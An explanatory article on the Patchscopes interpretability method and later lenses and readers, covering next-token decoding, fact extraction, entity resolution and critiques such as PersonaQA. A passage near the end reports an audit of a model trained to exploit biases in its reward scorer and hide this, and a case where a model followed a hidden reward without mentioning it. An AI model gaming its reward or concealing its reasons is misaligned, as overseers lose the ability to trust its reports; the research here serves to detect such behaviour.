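# The Patchscopes Experiments: Entity Resolution, Multi-Hop Reasoning and Cross-Model Inspection

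## What is a Patchscope, and how early can it read a model's next word?

Patchscopes is a method for examining what information a language model holds partway through its computation. It copies an internal state from one run of a model into a second run, whose prompt leads the model to put that state into words. Asma Ghandeharioun, Avi Caciularu, Adam Pearce, Lucas Dixon and Mor Geva, of Google Research and Tel Aviv University, presented the method in January 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning the same year. "Patchscopes" refers to the general framework, and a Patchscope is one particular set-up within it.

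A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, which each layer of the model updates in turn. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026), the state at the first layer encodes little more than the token's identity. At the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding matrix turns the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the model's prediction of the next token. Each layer in between adds what it has computed, and the attention mechanism lets a token's state take in information from the tokens before it. The state for "CEO" can therefore come to include which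 company the sentence is about, though a person couldn't tell that by looking at the numbers.

Patching means replacing a hidden state in one run with a hidden state from another run. Researchers had mostly used it to find out which states matter, by overwriting a state and checking whether the model's answer changed. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) proposed using it instead to translate hidden states into readable text, since language models are already good at producing it.

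In a Google Research post of 11 April 2024, Caciularu and Ghandeharioun (2024) called the framework "a breakthrough in understanding how language models work". They wrote that one Patchscope "uniformly outperforms" older methods at reading a model's next word from layer 10 onward, and that others extract facts and describe how a model resolves a name. They also wrote that a large model can be used to explain a small one and that patching can repair faulty reasoning.

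### How a Patchscope works

The paper's opening illustration decodes the hidden state of the word "CEO", in four steps.

1. The inspected model runs on a source prompt that contains "CEO". The experimenter keeps the hidden state of that token at one chosen layer, the source layer.
2. If necessary, a mapping function converts the state into a form that suits the place it is going to.
3. The reading model, which may be the same model, runs on a target prompt as far as a chosen target layer. This prompt shows a few strings, each followed by its own repetition, and ends in a question mark.
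4. The experimenter overwrites the state of the question mark with the state of "CEO", and the run continues from there to the end.

The Google post gives an example prompt, "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", in which the question mark is a placeholder. The text before it repeats each item, so the most natural continuation is a word for whatever has replaced the placeholder. The post applies this prompt to the word "It" in a passage that begins "Patchscopes is robust." With the state from the fourth layer, the model generates "Patchscopes". In this hand-picked case, the pronoun's state at that layer already contains enough information for the model to name what the pronoun refers to.

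In the paper's notation, four things fix the hidden state under inspection, $(S, i, M, \ell)$: the source prompt $S$, the position $i$ of the token within it, the inspected model $M$ and the source layer $\ell$. Five more fix the Patchscope, $(T, i^*, f, M^*, \ell^*)$: the target prompt $T$, the position $i^*$ of the placeholder, the mapping function $f$, the reading model $M^*$ (the paper's "target model") and the target layer $\ell^*$. The patch itself is the replacement

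$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell}),$$

where $h_i^{\ell}$ is the state taken from the source run and $\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ the state it overwrites. When a model reads its own states, $f$ can be the identity, which changes nothing. When the two models differ, or when the state has to jump between distant layers, $f$ may be an affine map: a learned matrix plus a learned offset.

This notation is general enough to take in methods that are older than Patchscopes. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*, takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and applies the unembedding matrix to it directly, as though it were already a final state. The tuned lens of Belrose, Furman, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, refines that technique, which they found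 "often brittle", by first passing the state through an affine map learned separately for each layer. Both compute

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U f(h_i^{\ell})),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and softmax turns scores into probabilities. In Patchscope terms, both patch the state into the last layer of the same model, with $f$ as the identity for the logit lens and an affine map for the tuned lens. No layer follows the patch, so no attention can reach the other tokens, and the choice of target prompt makes no difference. Once the target layer is lower down, the prompt starts to matter, and this is the freedom that the new Patchscopes exploit.

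Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers that run after the patch can add information, so a correct answer does not guarantee that the patched state stored everything needed to produce it. Nothing else from the source prompt can affect the answer, because the second run never sees that prompt. The results therefore show that some information can be decoded from the state with the help of the later computation. The Google post uses looser wording, describing how the model "internally comprehends" a word.

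A Patchscope has a source layer and a target layer, and nobody knows in advance which ones will work. In two of their experiments, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried many and counted an item as correct if at least one attempt produced the right answer within 20 generated tokens. Under this any-layer scoring, extracting a fact about an entity takes one success at any target layer, and answering a two-step question takes one success at any pair of source and target layers. A 40-layer model such as Vicuna 13B has 1,600 such pairs. If each of 28 attempts had an independent 5% chance of hitting the answer by luck, at least one would hit it 76% of the time. Real attempts are far from independent, so luck probably inflates the scores less than this, but any-layer scores are still closer to a ceiling than to what a user would get from one fixed setting. The next-token experiment avoids this problem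 because it scores every layer separately.

### Reading the next token

The experiment tests, in the paper's words, "how early in the computation the model has concluded its final prediction". The source prompt is ordinary text cut at a random point. The aim is to recover, from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, the prediction that the model makes at its last layer.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues built the token identity Patchscope to read a model's next word from its hidden states. Its target prompt has the form "tok1 → tok1; tok2 → tok2; ...; tok_k", with random tokens, and the patch replaces the final token's state. The source and target layers are the same, so a state from layer 15 goes in at layer 15, and every layer above it runs as usual.

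| Method | Mapping | Target layer | Layers that run after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity | Last | None |
| Tuned lens | Learned affine map | Last | None |
| Token identity Patchscope | Identity | Same as source layer | All that remain |

The experiments used four open models: LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B (B stands for billion parameters). The tuned lens's affine maps were fitted on 10,000 random samples from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection, while the Patchscope needs no training. Evaluation used 2,000 random samples from the same collection.

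The two measures are precision@1 and surprisal. Precision@1 is the share of samples for which the method's top token matches the model's. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model's final distribution gives to the method's top token. Lower is better, so a near miss is penalized less than a token the model gives little probability. Suppose the model ends up giving "large" 40% and "big" 30%, and a method picks "big". This is a miss under precision@1, but its surprisal is 1.2, not much worse than the 0.9 for "large".

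From layer 10 upwards, the token identity Patchscope beat both lenses on all four models. The gain reached 98% in layers 18 to 22, which is probably a relative improvement. Layer 10 is a quarter of the way up the two 13B models, which have 40 layers, and about a third of the way up GPT-J, which has 28. Below layer 10, all the methods did badly. The Patchscope did about as well as the logit lens, and the tuned lens did slightly better. Ghandeharioun and colleagues expected this because the model is still gathering the context of each token in those layers.

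Because a Patchscope depends on a prompt, a different prompt might give a different answer. *Patchscopes* tested this on LLaMA2 13B with five random series of demonstration tokens, of varying length, and the results stayed stable, most clearly in the upper layers. Later users have been a little more careful. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) applies the same Patchscope to the difference between two models' hidden states, and uses three sets of demonstration tokens to reduce artifacts from the particular tokens in the prompt.

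The more informative check removes the demonstrations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues patched the state into a row of padding tokens followed by a single ordinary token, at the same position as in the source prompt. This prompt did worse overall than the repetition prompt. Since both versions run the same remaining layers, the demonstrations must contribute something. The paper does not break down how much of the lead over the lenses would remain without them.

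### Recovering a prediction that the model has not yet made

The comparison with the lenses is uneven because the Patchscope uses more computation, as the paper's appendix acknowledges. At layer 10 of a 40-layer model, the logit lens skips the remaining 30 layers and the tuned lens replaces them with one affine map, while the Patchscope runs all 30.

Patching a state back into the same prompt, position and layer it came from reproduces the model's own output exactly, so Precision@1 is 100% at every layer, including the first. This doesn't show that the model settles on its next word in layer 1, because the later layers still have access to the whole source prompt. The token identity Patchscope removes that prompt, so its score at a given layer measures how often the remaining layers can finish the prediction from one token's state, without access to the rest of the text.

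That is a real finding about the model, but it concerns when the last token's state contains the information needed for the prediction. Take the prompt "The capital of France is". At some middle layer, the state for "is" might hold the ideas of a capital and of France, while the step that produces "Paris" is still a few layers higher. A lens applied at that point would not output "Paris", but a Patchscope could well do so, because the second run carries out the missing step. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the prediction can be recovered from layer 15, but not the stronger claim that the model has computed it by then. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that early states in most cases carry the prediction information regardless of context. In the weaker sense, this is reasonable for layers above the tenth, but it does not answer their opening question about when the model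 has concluded its prediction.

The comparison may also have used a weak version of the tuned lens. Gurnee and colleagues describe the published method as training the lens to match the model's output distribution. Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead fitted their affine maps by least squares, to bring the mapped state close to the final hidden state. A state in LLaMA2 13B has 5,120 numbers, so 10,000 training samples provide fewer than two examples per coefficient for each predicted number. A lens trained on more text to match the output distribution might have narrowed the gap.

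### Layer reading in 2026

Work since then has cast doubt on next-token accuracy as a yardstick. The main new method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic announced in *A global workspace in language models* (2026) on 6 July. It starts from a causal question: if a hidden state at layer $\ell$ changes slightly, how do the final-layer states at that position and at all later ones change? A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the answer for one prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer, and then read a state as

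$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)),$$

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before the unembedding. The logit lens is the case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. The output is a ranked list of tokens that the state disposes the model to say, now or later in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. At predicting the next token, the tuned lens was the best at every depth and the J-lens was the worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. They regard this as a merit. On six families of prompts in which the model has to work out a known intermediate concept, one that appears in neither the input nor the output, the order changed: the J-lens recovered the concept most reliably in all six and the tuned lens least. One multi-hop prompt has the answer "red". The J-lens shows "color",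 then "Mars", then "red" as the layers go up, whereas the tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the depth onwards. It has learned to guess where the computation will end, and so it hides the steps on the way. (These recovery scores also accept a hit at any layer, but the rule is the same for all three lenses.)

A Patchscope runs the rest of the network, so it has an even better way to reach the final word than a trained affine map does. Its high next-token score may come from the same running ahead, so the score isn't evidence that the Patchscope exposes what the model is computing at that layer.

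The J-lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that in Sonnet 4.5 it is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an unsuccessful outside attempt to replicate the method on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

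In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced an improved version of the J-lens, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. They traced part of the noise to token positions whose derivatives corrupt the average. The J++ lens sorts each layer's hidden states into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it surfaced intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, then used both lenses to look for hidden behaviours trained into a model. Reading weight differences through the J++ lens instead of the logit lens improved the ranking of the telltale word in all 12 of their settings. The J-lens rarely improved the ranking once they combined all the layers, and both lenses gave mixed results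 for differences between hidden states.

No published test appears to compare either Jacobian lens with a Patchscope. Gurnee and colleagues mention patching into a prompt as one of several methods that produce free text, which can express relations and multi-word concepts that their lens cannot. These methods take more compute, though, and are more likely to produce fluent descriptions with no basis in the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues call the two approaches complementary, as does *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026). The nearest thing to a comparison is an older paper, *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), which uses the logit lens and the token identity Patchscope on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and gets broadly similar findings from both. Anthropic's six prompt families would suit a direct test because each has a known intermediate concept.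 A Patchscope that skips to the final answer would miss that concept, as the tuned lens does.

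## Can it extract facts about an entity, and whose facts are they?

The token identity prompt gets a model to turn a hidden state into a word. Other target prompts can get it to state a fact about whatever the hidden state represents. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used such prompts to test what information a model's hidden state for a name contains about the named entity.

Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States", "largest city of" and "New York City". For this example, the source prompt is a snippet of Wikipedia text, at most 20 tokens long, that mentions the United States, and the target prompt is "The largest city in x". The experimenter replaces the state of "x" with the state of "States", the last token of the name. The answer counts as correct if "New York City" appears in the next 20 tokens the model generates.

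GPT-J 6B served as both the inspected model and the reading model. The facts came from a collection of 33 relations by Hernandez and colleagues. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only the facts that GPT-J completes correctly when it reads the prompt as ordinary text. This left twelve relations with enough data, for a total of 1,453 datapoints.

The baseline was a probe, a small classifier that predicts the object from the hidden state of the subject's last token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained one for each layer. The table shows accuracy on four of the twelve tasks, averaged over source layers.

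| Task | Patchscope | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Country currency | 51.0% | 17.7% |
| Company CEO | 47.8% | 5.0% |
| Substance phase | 91.9% | 73.8% |
| Object superclass | 54.8% | 65.6% |

The Patchscope was significantly better on six tasks and significantly worse on one, object superclass (the broader category a thing belongs to). The other five showed no significant difference.

Accuracy depended heavily on the source layer. The Patchscope beat the probe throughout the early layers, matched or beat it in the middle ones, and did worse almost only in the late ones. Ghandeharioun and colleagues explain that training rewards predicting the next token, so in late layers the hidden state for "States" carries less information about the country and more about the word that follows it in the snippet. The fact may still be there, in a form that the reading model can't easily use. They suggest that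 a learned mapping might recover it, but they did not test this.

### Problems with the probe comparison

Any-layer scoring gave the Patchscope one attempt per target layer to name the object, while the probe was scored only on its top choice. This difference matters most when there are few possible answers, as with the phase of a substance.

The probes also had very little training data. Six of the twelve tasks had fewer than 40 datapoints, and three-fold cross-validation leaves only two thirds of those for training. A probe can also pick only from answers that appeared in its training data. Most companies have a CEO of their own, so a probe trained on other companies has usually never seen the right name. The paper's appendix lists seven more tasks on which the probe scored zero, including the largest-city task, where the Patchscope scored 67.8%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues rightly present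 the Patchscope's not needing a fixed list of answers as an advantage. But because the probe does need one, its 5.0% on CEOs is weak evidence about whether the state contains the CEO.

Another weakness is that the significance test treats each layer as a separate observation, although neighbouring layers hold similar states and every layer is tested on the same facts. A tiny p-value therefore shows that the gap is consistent across GPT-J's layers, not that it would hold for new facts or another model. The appendix describes the test as covering a 40-layer model, but GPT-J has 28. The published t and p values fit about 27 pairs of observations, so the error is probably in the description, not the calculation.

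The experiment shows that a Patchscope can recover many facts from a single state without any training data. It is still unclear how it would compare with a well-trained probe if both were scored the same way.

A state from an early layer may only identify the United States, and the layers that run after the patch may then supply New York City. When the same model is both source and target, the score can't show whether the fact came from the patched state or from those later layers, and no comparison with a probe can settle the question.

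### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, first posted in September 2025 and published at ICML 2026. They define privileged information as knowledge about a model that can be obtained from its internal states but not from its input text or by prompting it. If a Patchscope yields only what anyone could learn by reading the prompt, it adds little as a tool for inspecting models.

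In their first test, they gave the model the source text followed by the question, without any hidden states. They compared its answers with those of a Patchscope and of a reading model trained by a method called LatentQA. The test covered six of the original tasks and two newer models. Where hidden states were used, each model read its own.

| Average accuracy over six tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
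|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Patchscope | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LatentQA reader | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Neither method did better on average than asking the model directly. The Patchscope scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues reran the Llama experiment with the jobs in sequence instead of in parallel on separate processors, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49, still well below the text baseline. When they used one fixed pair of layers, patching from layer 15 into the first layer of the reading model, the average fell to about 0.10. Another pair might have done better, but the drop gives some idea of how much any-layer scoring raises the scores.

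The original experiment could not have passed this test either. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J completes correctly from text, so a text-only baseline would have scored 100%. This filter makes sense for testing whether a known fact can be decoded from one state, but it also prevents the experiment from providing any evidence of privileged information.

Li and colleagues then asked whether hidden states contain enough of the input for a reading model to recover the text and answer from it in the same way. They trained separate models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a prompt from its hidden states at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to a model that had no access to the states.

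The reconstruction from all the tokens' states was almost word for word, scoring above 95 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original text on a scale of 0 to 100. On most tasks, answers based on this reconstruction were roughly as good as the LatentQA reader's. That reader also receives every token's state, so its success could come from ordinary reading comprehension.

The result for Patchscopes is weaker because a Patchscope gets only one state. Reconstruction from a single state scored between 3 and 13 on BLEU and tended to keep the kind of thing mentioned but lose the specifics. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Answers from these rough texts matched or beat the Patchscope on currencies, foods and products, but reached at most 0.49 on athletes' sports, against the Patchscope's 0.73, and at most 0.09 on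 constellations, against its 0.28. The experiment doesn't show whether the Patchscope did better on those two because the state holds something useful that the reconstruction missed or because the Patchscope had many attempts.

### Facts about invented people

To find out whether the answers came from the inspected model's knowledge or the reading model's, Li and colleagues needed facts that only one of the models had learned. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game, and generated about 36,000 biographies and interviews. They fine-tuned only the inspected model on these texts. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions.

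| Version | Example | What a reading model could guess |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaQA | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | Much of it, from the name |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | Only common answers, by luck |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes zephyrball | Nothing |

The source prompt was "My name is" followed by the person's name, and the target prompts were phrases such as "The country of origin for x". On the Fantasy version, both the Patchscope and the LatentQA reader scored 0.00 on all six attributes. The fine-tuned model had learned the facts. When prompted with text, it recalled 50% to 92% of them, depending on the attribute.

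For the Shuffled version, Li and colleagues took states from the model trained on the shuffled facts and had the LatentQA reader answer questions about countries. Its answers matched the shuffled facts, which the inspected model had learned, 3% of the time and the original, stereotypical facts 94% of the time. For example, the inspected model had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, but the reader still answered Pakistan, presumably because it extracted the name from the state and inferred the rest.

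In this version, the Patchscope scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games, but repeated guessing accounts for most of that, because there are few popular sports and games to choose from. Li and colleagues tested this by prompting a model once for each layer without giving it any hidden states, using a different random seed each time, and counting a success if any of the answers was correct. This baseline scored 0.19 on both.

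They also reversed the roles, using a larger Fantasy set of 200 people. The reading model had learned about some of these people, and the inspected model had learned about none, so a faithful reader should score zero. The Patchscope scored between 0.24 and 0.50, and the LatentQA reader between 0.12 and 0.45. When the inspected model had learned about all 200, the Patchscope's scores were similar, from 0.18 to 0.47. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses probably account for part of the scores, but the inspected model can't have supplied facts it had never learned.

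### How far the criticism reaches

The comparison of 0.38 with 0.64 is partly unfair to Patchscopes, because the text baseline receives the whole input while the Patchscope receives only one vector. Li and colleagues' results bear on the stronger reading, that the answer reflects the inspected model's knowledge. They don't refute the original claim, which was only about what can be decoded from a state.

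The zeros on the Fantasy data have another possible explanation. A model processing "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not need to retrieve his favourite food, so the state may identify him without containing that fact. Li and colleagues trained probes on similar states from the larger Fantasy set, and these scored between 0.18 and 0.38 with at most ten answers to choose from. The facts were therefore at best faintly present, and a Patchscope could fail for that reason as well as because the reading model substituted its own knowledge. The 94% result on countries is harder to explain this way, although it comes from the LatentQA reader, not a Patchscope.

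The experiments mostly use question answering, on models of about 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and say that reading methods may still yield insights if researchers test them with proper controls. If a model in a Patchscope reads its own states and produces a fact, it does have that fact, but a plain prompt would usually have shown this too. If a different model reads the states, the fact may come from that model instead.

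### Training a model to read hidden states

A reading model that hasn't been trained to interpret vectors inserted into its prompt from elsewhere often fails badly. In an example from Li and colleagues, the source text was a snippet about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, but the Patchscope answered a question about the currency with the United Arab Emirates dirham. One response is to train the reader. LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, fine-tunes a model on questions about hidden states. Researchers already know the answers because an instruction in the source prompt determines them. For example, if the prompt tells an assistant to bring up quantum mechanics, the reader learns to predict this from the hidden states.

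This makes the answers more accurate but doesn't by itself show where they come from. The correct answers in training derive from the source text, so a reader can succeed by recovering that text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) criticises earlier work for training such readers on narrow data and testing them on similar data. It trains readers on a wider range of tasks and evaluates them on practical tasks that differ greatly from the training and allow comparison with other methods. This tests whether the skill generalises, but a reader could still generalise by reconstructing the input well.

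Anthropic's approach does away with the known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from two copies of the inspected model. One copy turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which they measure as the fraction of variance explained:

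$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $h$ is the original state, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average state. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The versions for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score means that the description as a whole carries information about the state, but individual sentences can still be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false claims about the input, such as quotations that appear nowhere in it, and that the rate of these claims stayed roughly the same during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details. The descriptions sometimes copy sentences from the input, though they are too short to reproduce a long input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues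 concede that a language model given the full input would probably do well on their accuracy tests. Li and colleagues raise the same objection to the Patchscope tasks.

Their better evidence comes from interventions. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to name a random odd number, while its system prompt contained a line of code rewarding even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the description of its state did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, rebuilt a state from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's state at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. Since the edit did not specify which number to choose, the description had probably captured something the model was using. However, the setting is fragile, and the original behaviour did not appear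 through Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence from an audit. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents investigated the model with various tools. Agents with the autoencoder could identify the root cause of its behavior without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. This comes closer to privileged information, because the model had learned to hide the answer from anyone who asked.

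It still isn't fully clear whose facts the description contains. The autoencoder began as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained the secret, and the description could have come from those weights instead of the state. This matters less to an auditor than it did in PersonaQA, because the copy contains the same facts as the inspected model. It would matter for a claim about what the model was representing at a particular moment.

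Li and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by finding inputs to which the inspected model and the reading model respond differently, then checking whether the reading model's answer changes when it receives the inspected model's states. The same test could be run with an autoencoder trained on one version of a model and applied to another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions, though they did not study this carefully.

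## How does a model work out whom a name refers to, and can a larger model describe it better?

Most names take up several tokens, which the model has to combine. "Alexander the Great" ends in "Great", which could also begin "Great Britain" or "Great Depression". Earlier research had shown that the model builds its representation of the person at that last token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues wanted to see how this happens layer by layer. A probe was unsuitable because it can only choose from a preset list of answers, and nobody would have thought to include "Great Britain" on the list for Alexander.

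The target prompt gives three names with short descriptions, followed by a placeholder: "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor, Samsung: ..., x". The source prompt is the name under study. The experimenters take the state of its last token from one of the first ten layers of Vicuna 13B and insert it at the same layer in place of "x". The model then continues the pattern by completing the name, if it seems unfinished, and describing it.

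Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the names of the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, a question-answering dataset, and compared each generated description with a short one from Wikipedia. Their main measure, RougeL, is higher when more words appear in the same order in both texts. Two other measures, one based on shared words and one on similarity of meaning, gave similar trends.

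### From Wales to Diana

The table shows two of their examples in shortened form.

| Layer | "Diana, Princess of Wales" (Vicuna 13B) | "Alexander the Great" (Pythia 12B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A country in the United Kingdom | Great Britain, a country in the EU |
| 2 | A country in the United Kingdom | The "Great Wall Street Crash of 1929" |
| 3 | A country in Europe | The "Great Wall Street Bubble", or Great Depression |
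| 4 | A title of female sovereigns and queens consort | "Great Wall Street" in New York |
| 5 | A title of the Prince of Wales's wife | An ancient Greek ruler |
| 6 | Diana, first wife of Prince Charles | Not listed |

For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the description fits only the word "Wales" for the first three layers. At layer 4 it describes a royal title, so it must include information from "Princess", and at layer 6 it describes Diana herself. For "Alexander the Great", the description fits only "Great" for four layers, then identifies Alexander with no intermediate stage. Other names are resolved sooner, with Vicuna describing Will Smith and Queen Victoria correctly from layer 3.

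On average, overlap with Wikipedia rises over the first five layers and then slowly falls, in both Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B. Rare entities score much lower than popular ones. This gap is hard to interpret, because a model might combine the tokens of an obscure name correctly and still score low for lack of information about the entity.

The source prompt also has no context that could help identify anyone, so the experiment tests how a model combines the parts of a name, not how it chooses between two people who share one. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing that choice. It takes about 160,000 mentions of 7,800 entities from running text and patches their hidden states from Llama 2 13B into a prompt where the reading model must choose whether X refers to A or B. The forced choice also leaves that model less room to invent an answer.

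### Placeholder contamination

At layer 1, Vicuna describes "Paris Hilton" as a type of pasta, apparently because the state contains only the fragment "ton". It describes the Hilton hotel chain in layers 2 to 4 and the socialite in layers 5 and 6. At layer 7 it writes "Placeholder for a variable or concept", and by layer 10 "x is a placeholder", describing the letter in the prompt instead of Hilton.

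Patching can leave traces of the placeholder "x" in the model, a problem that Ghandeharioun and colleagues call placeholder contamination. A patch at layer 7 replaces the state of "x" from that layer upwards, but the states computed at layers 1 to 6 remain. As the model generates each later word, its attention in those lower layers can still reach the old states. A higher target layer leaves more of them in place. The problem affects only answers of more than one token, so it does not arise in the next-token experiment.

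Some outputs mix the two sources. For example, the output for "James Bond" at layer 10 describes a variable that stands for a film's number in the Bond series.

The fall in overlap after layer 5 could be due to the state describing the name less clearly or to contamination from "x". These causes are hard to separate because the source and target layers rise together. Both probably contribute, since late source layers and late target layers each lowered accuracy in the fact-extraction experiment.

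The contamination varies between examples. "Queen Victoria" shows none through layer 10, and the published Pythia examples show none at all. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left open whether a different placeholder would help. In another patching task, *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) found that the exact token made little difference as long as it was neutral and consistently tokenized. If this also holds here, changing the placeholder letter won't fix the problem. Patching several layers at once, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest for future work, would at least remove more of the old states.

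### Will Smith or the Smithsonian?

Given the layer 1 state of "Will Smith", Vicuna continues with "sonian" and describes the museum, while Pythia continues with "& Wesson" and describes the gun maker. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the two models assign different likelihoods to the possible entities as they resolve the name.

A simpler explanation is possible, though the experiment did not test it. After one layer, the state for "Smith" may contain little beyond the token itself. Because the target prompt calls for a name and a description, the reading model would then complete the fragment in whatever way is most common in its training data. If so, the inspected model never represented the Smithsonian. Vicuna also turns "Johnson" into Johnson & Johnson, and Pythia turns the "Live" of "Saturday Night Live" into Live Nation. Pythia even completes the last piece of "Titanic" to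 "cloud" and describes Apple's storage service, which is surely not a stage in working out what the Titanic was.

The researchers also interpreted the outputs by hand, sometimes generously. Given the layer 3 state for "Nineteen Eighty-Four", Pythia describes a Chinese football club called "Lions". They took this as a sign that the state had incorporated "ighty-Four", because "ighty" appears in the name of a Chinese club, the Cangzhou Mighty Lions.

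A simple control would be to type "Smith" into the target prompt in place of "x". If the model still writes "Smithsonian", all we can learn about the inspected model from the layer 1 result is that "Will" has not yet had any visible effect.

This objection weakens the evidence from the intermediate entities more than the evidence from the timing. When Vicuna's description changes from a museum to an actor, new information has reached the state. Diana's intermediate steps are also harder to explain away, because a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales isn't a natural completion of "Wales". However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), which applies Patchscopes to two-step questions, warns that noisy text from shallow layers can overlap with the entity of interest by chance, and reports results with and without a filter for this.

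### How models assemble words from fragments

Tokenizers also split many ordinary words, and research on how models reassemble them gives an independent check on the timing. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) used a Patchscope with the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", which leaves less room for free association. The hidden state of a word's last piece replaces X, and the model has to reproduce the whole word. For instance, Llama 2 7B receives "unhappiness" as "un", "h" and "appiness". To repeat the word from the state of "appiness", the reading model needs information about the earlier pieces.

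The model repeated the word correctly in 64% of cases when given states from layers 5 to 7. The success rate rose steeply from about layer 3 and fell after layer 7. For 22.6% of the words, the model failed with states from every layer. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a hint that the model may not store them as whole words.

Kaplan and colleagues insert every state at the input layer. This replaces X from the start and leaves no earlier states of X to contaminate the answer. Late source layers still do worse, so part of the fall in the Vicuna experiment may be real. It might come from the shift towards predicting the next word, although a late state may also be a poor fit for the input layer.

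Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied the mechanism by intervention, without asking a model to describe anything. They split words that the tokenizer normally keeps whole, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and checked whether the last piece's state near the top of the network was similar to the intact word's. Some splits worked well and others badly, so they could copy components from a successful run into a failed one and see which ones repaired it.

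Llama 2 7B combines the pieces of a word mostly at layer 1, counting from zero. Attention brings in a weak signal from the earlier piece, and the layer's feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. When two words ended in the same piece, copying the attention output alone closed 53% of the gap between failure and success. Longer words take a few more layers. Two-piece words were mostly complete by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6.

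The depth varied across the twelve models Busigin and Pinter tested. Models with rotary position encoding, which lets attention use the distance between two tokens directly, needed 1 to 5 layers to close 80% of the gap. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10. BLOOM, the only model with a third scheme, fell in between. Busigin and Pinter suspect that models with absolute positions must first compute which token immediately precedes each token, but they did not test this.

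Vicuna and Pythia both use rotary encoding, so the rise over about five layers in the Patchscopes experiment is in the expected range. This supports the claim that models combine neighbouring tokens in their early layers.

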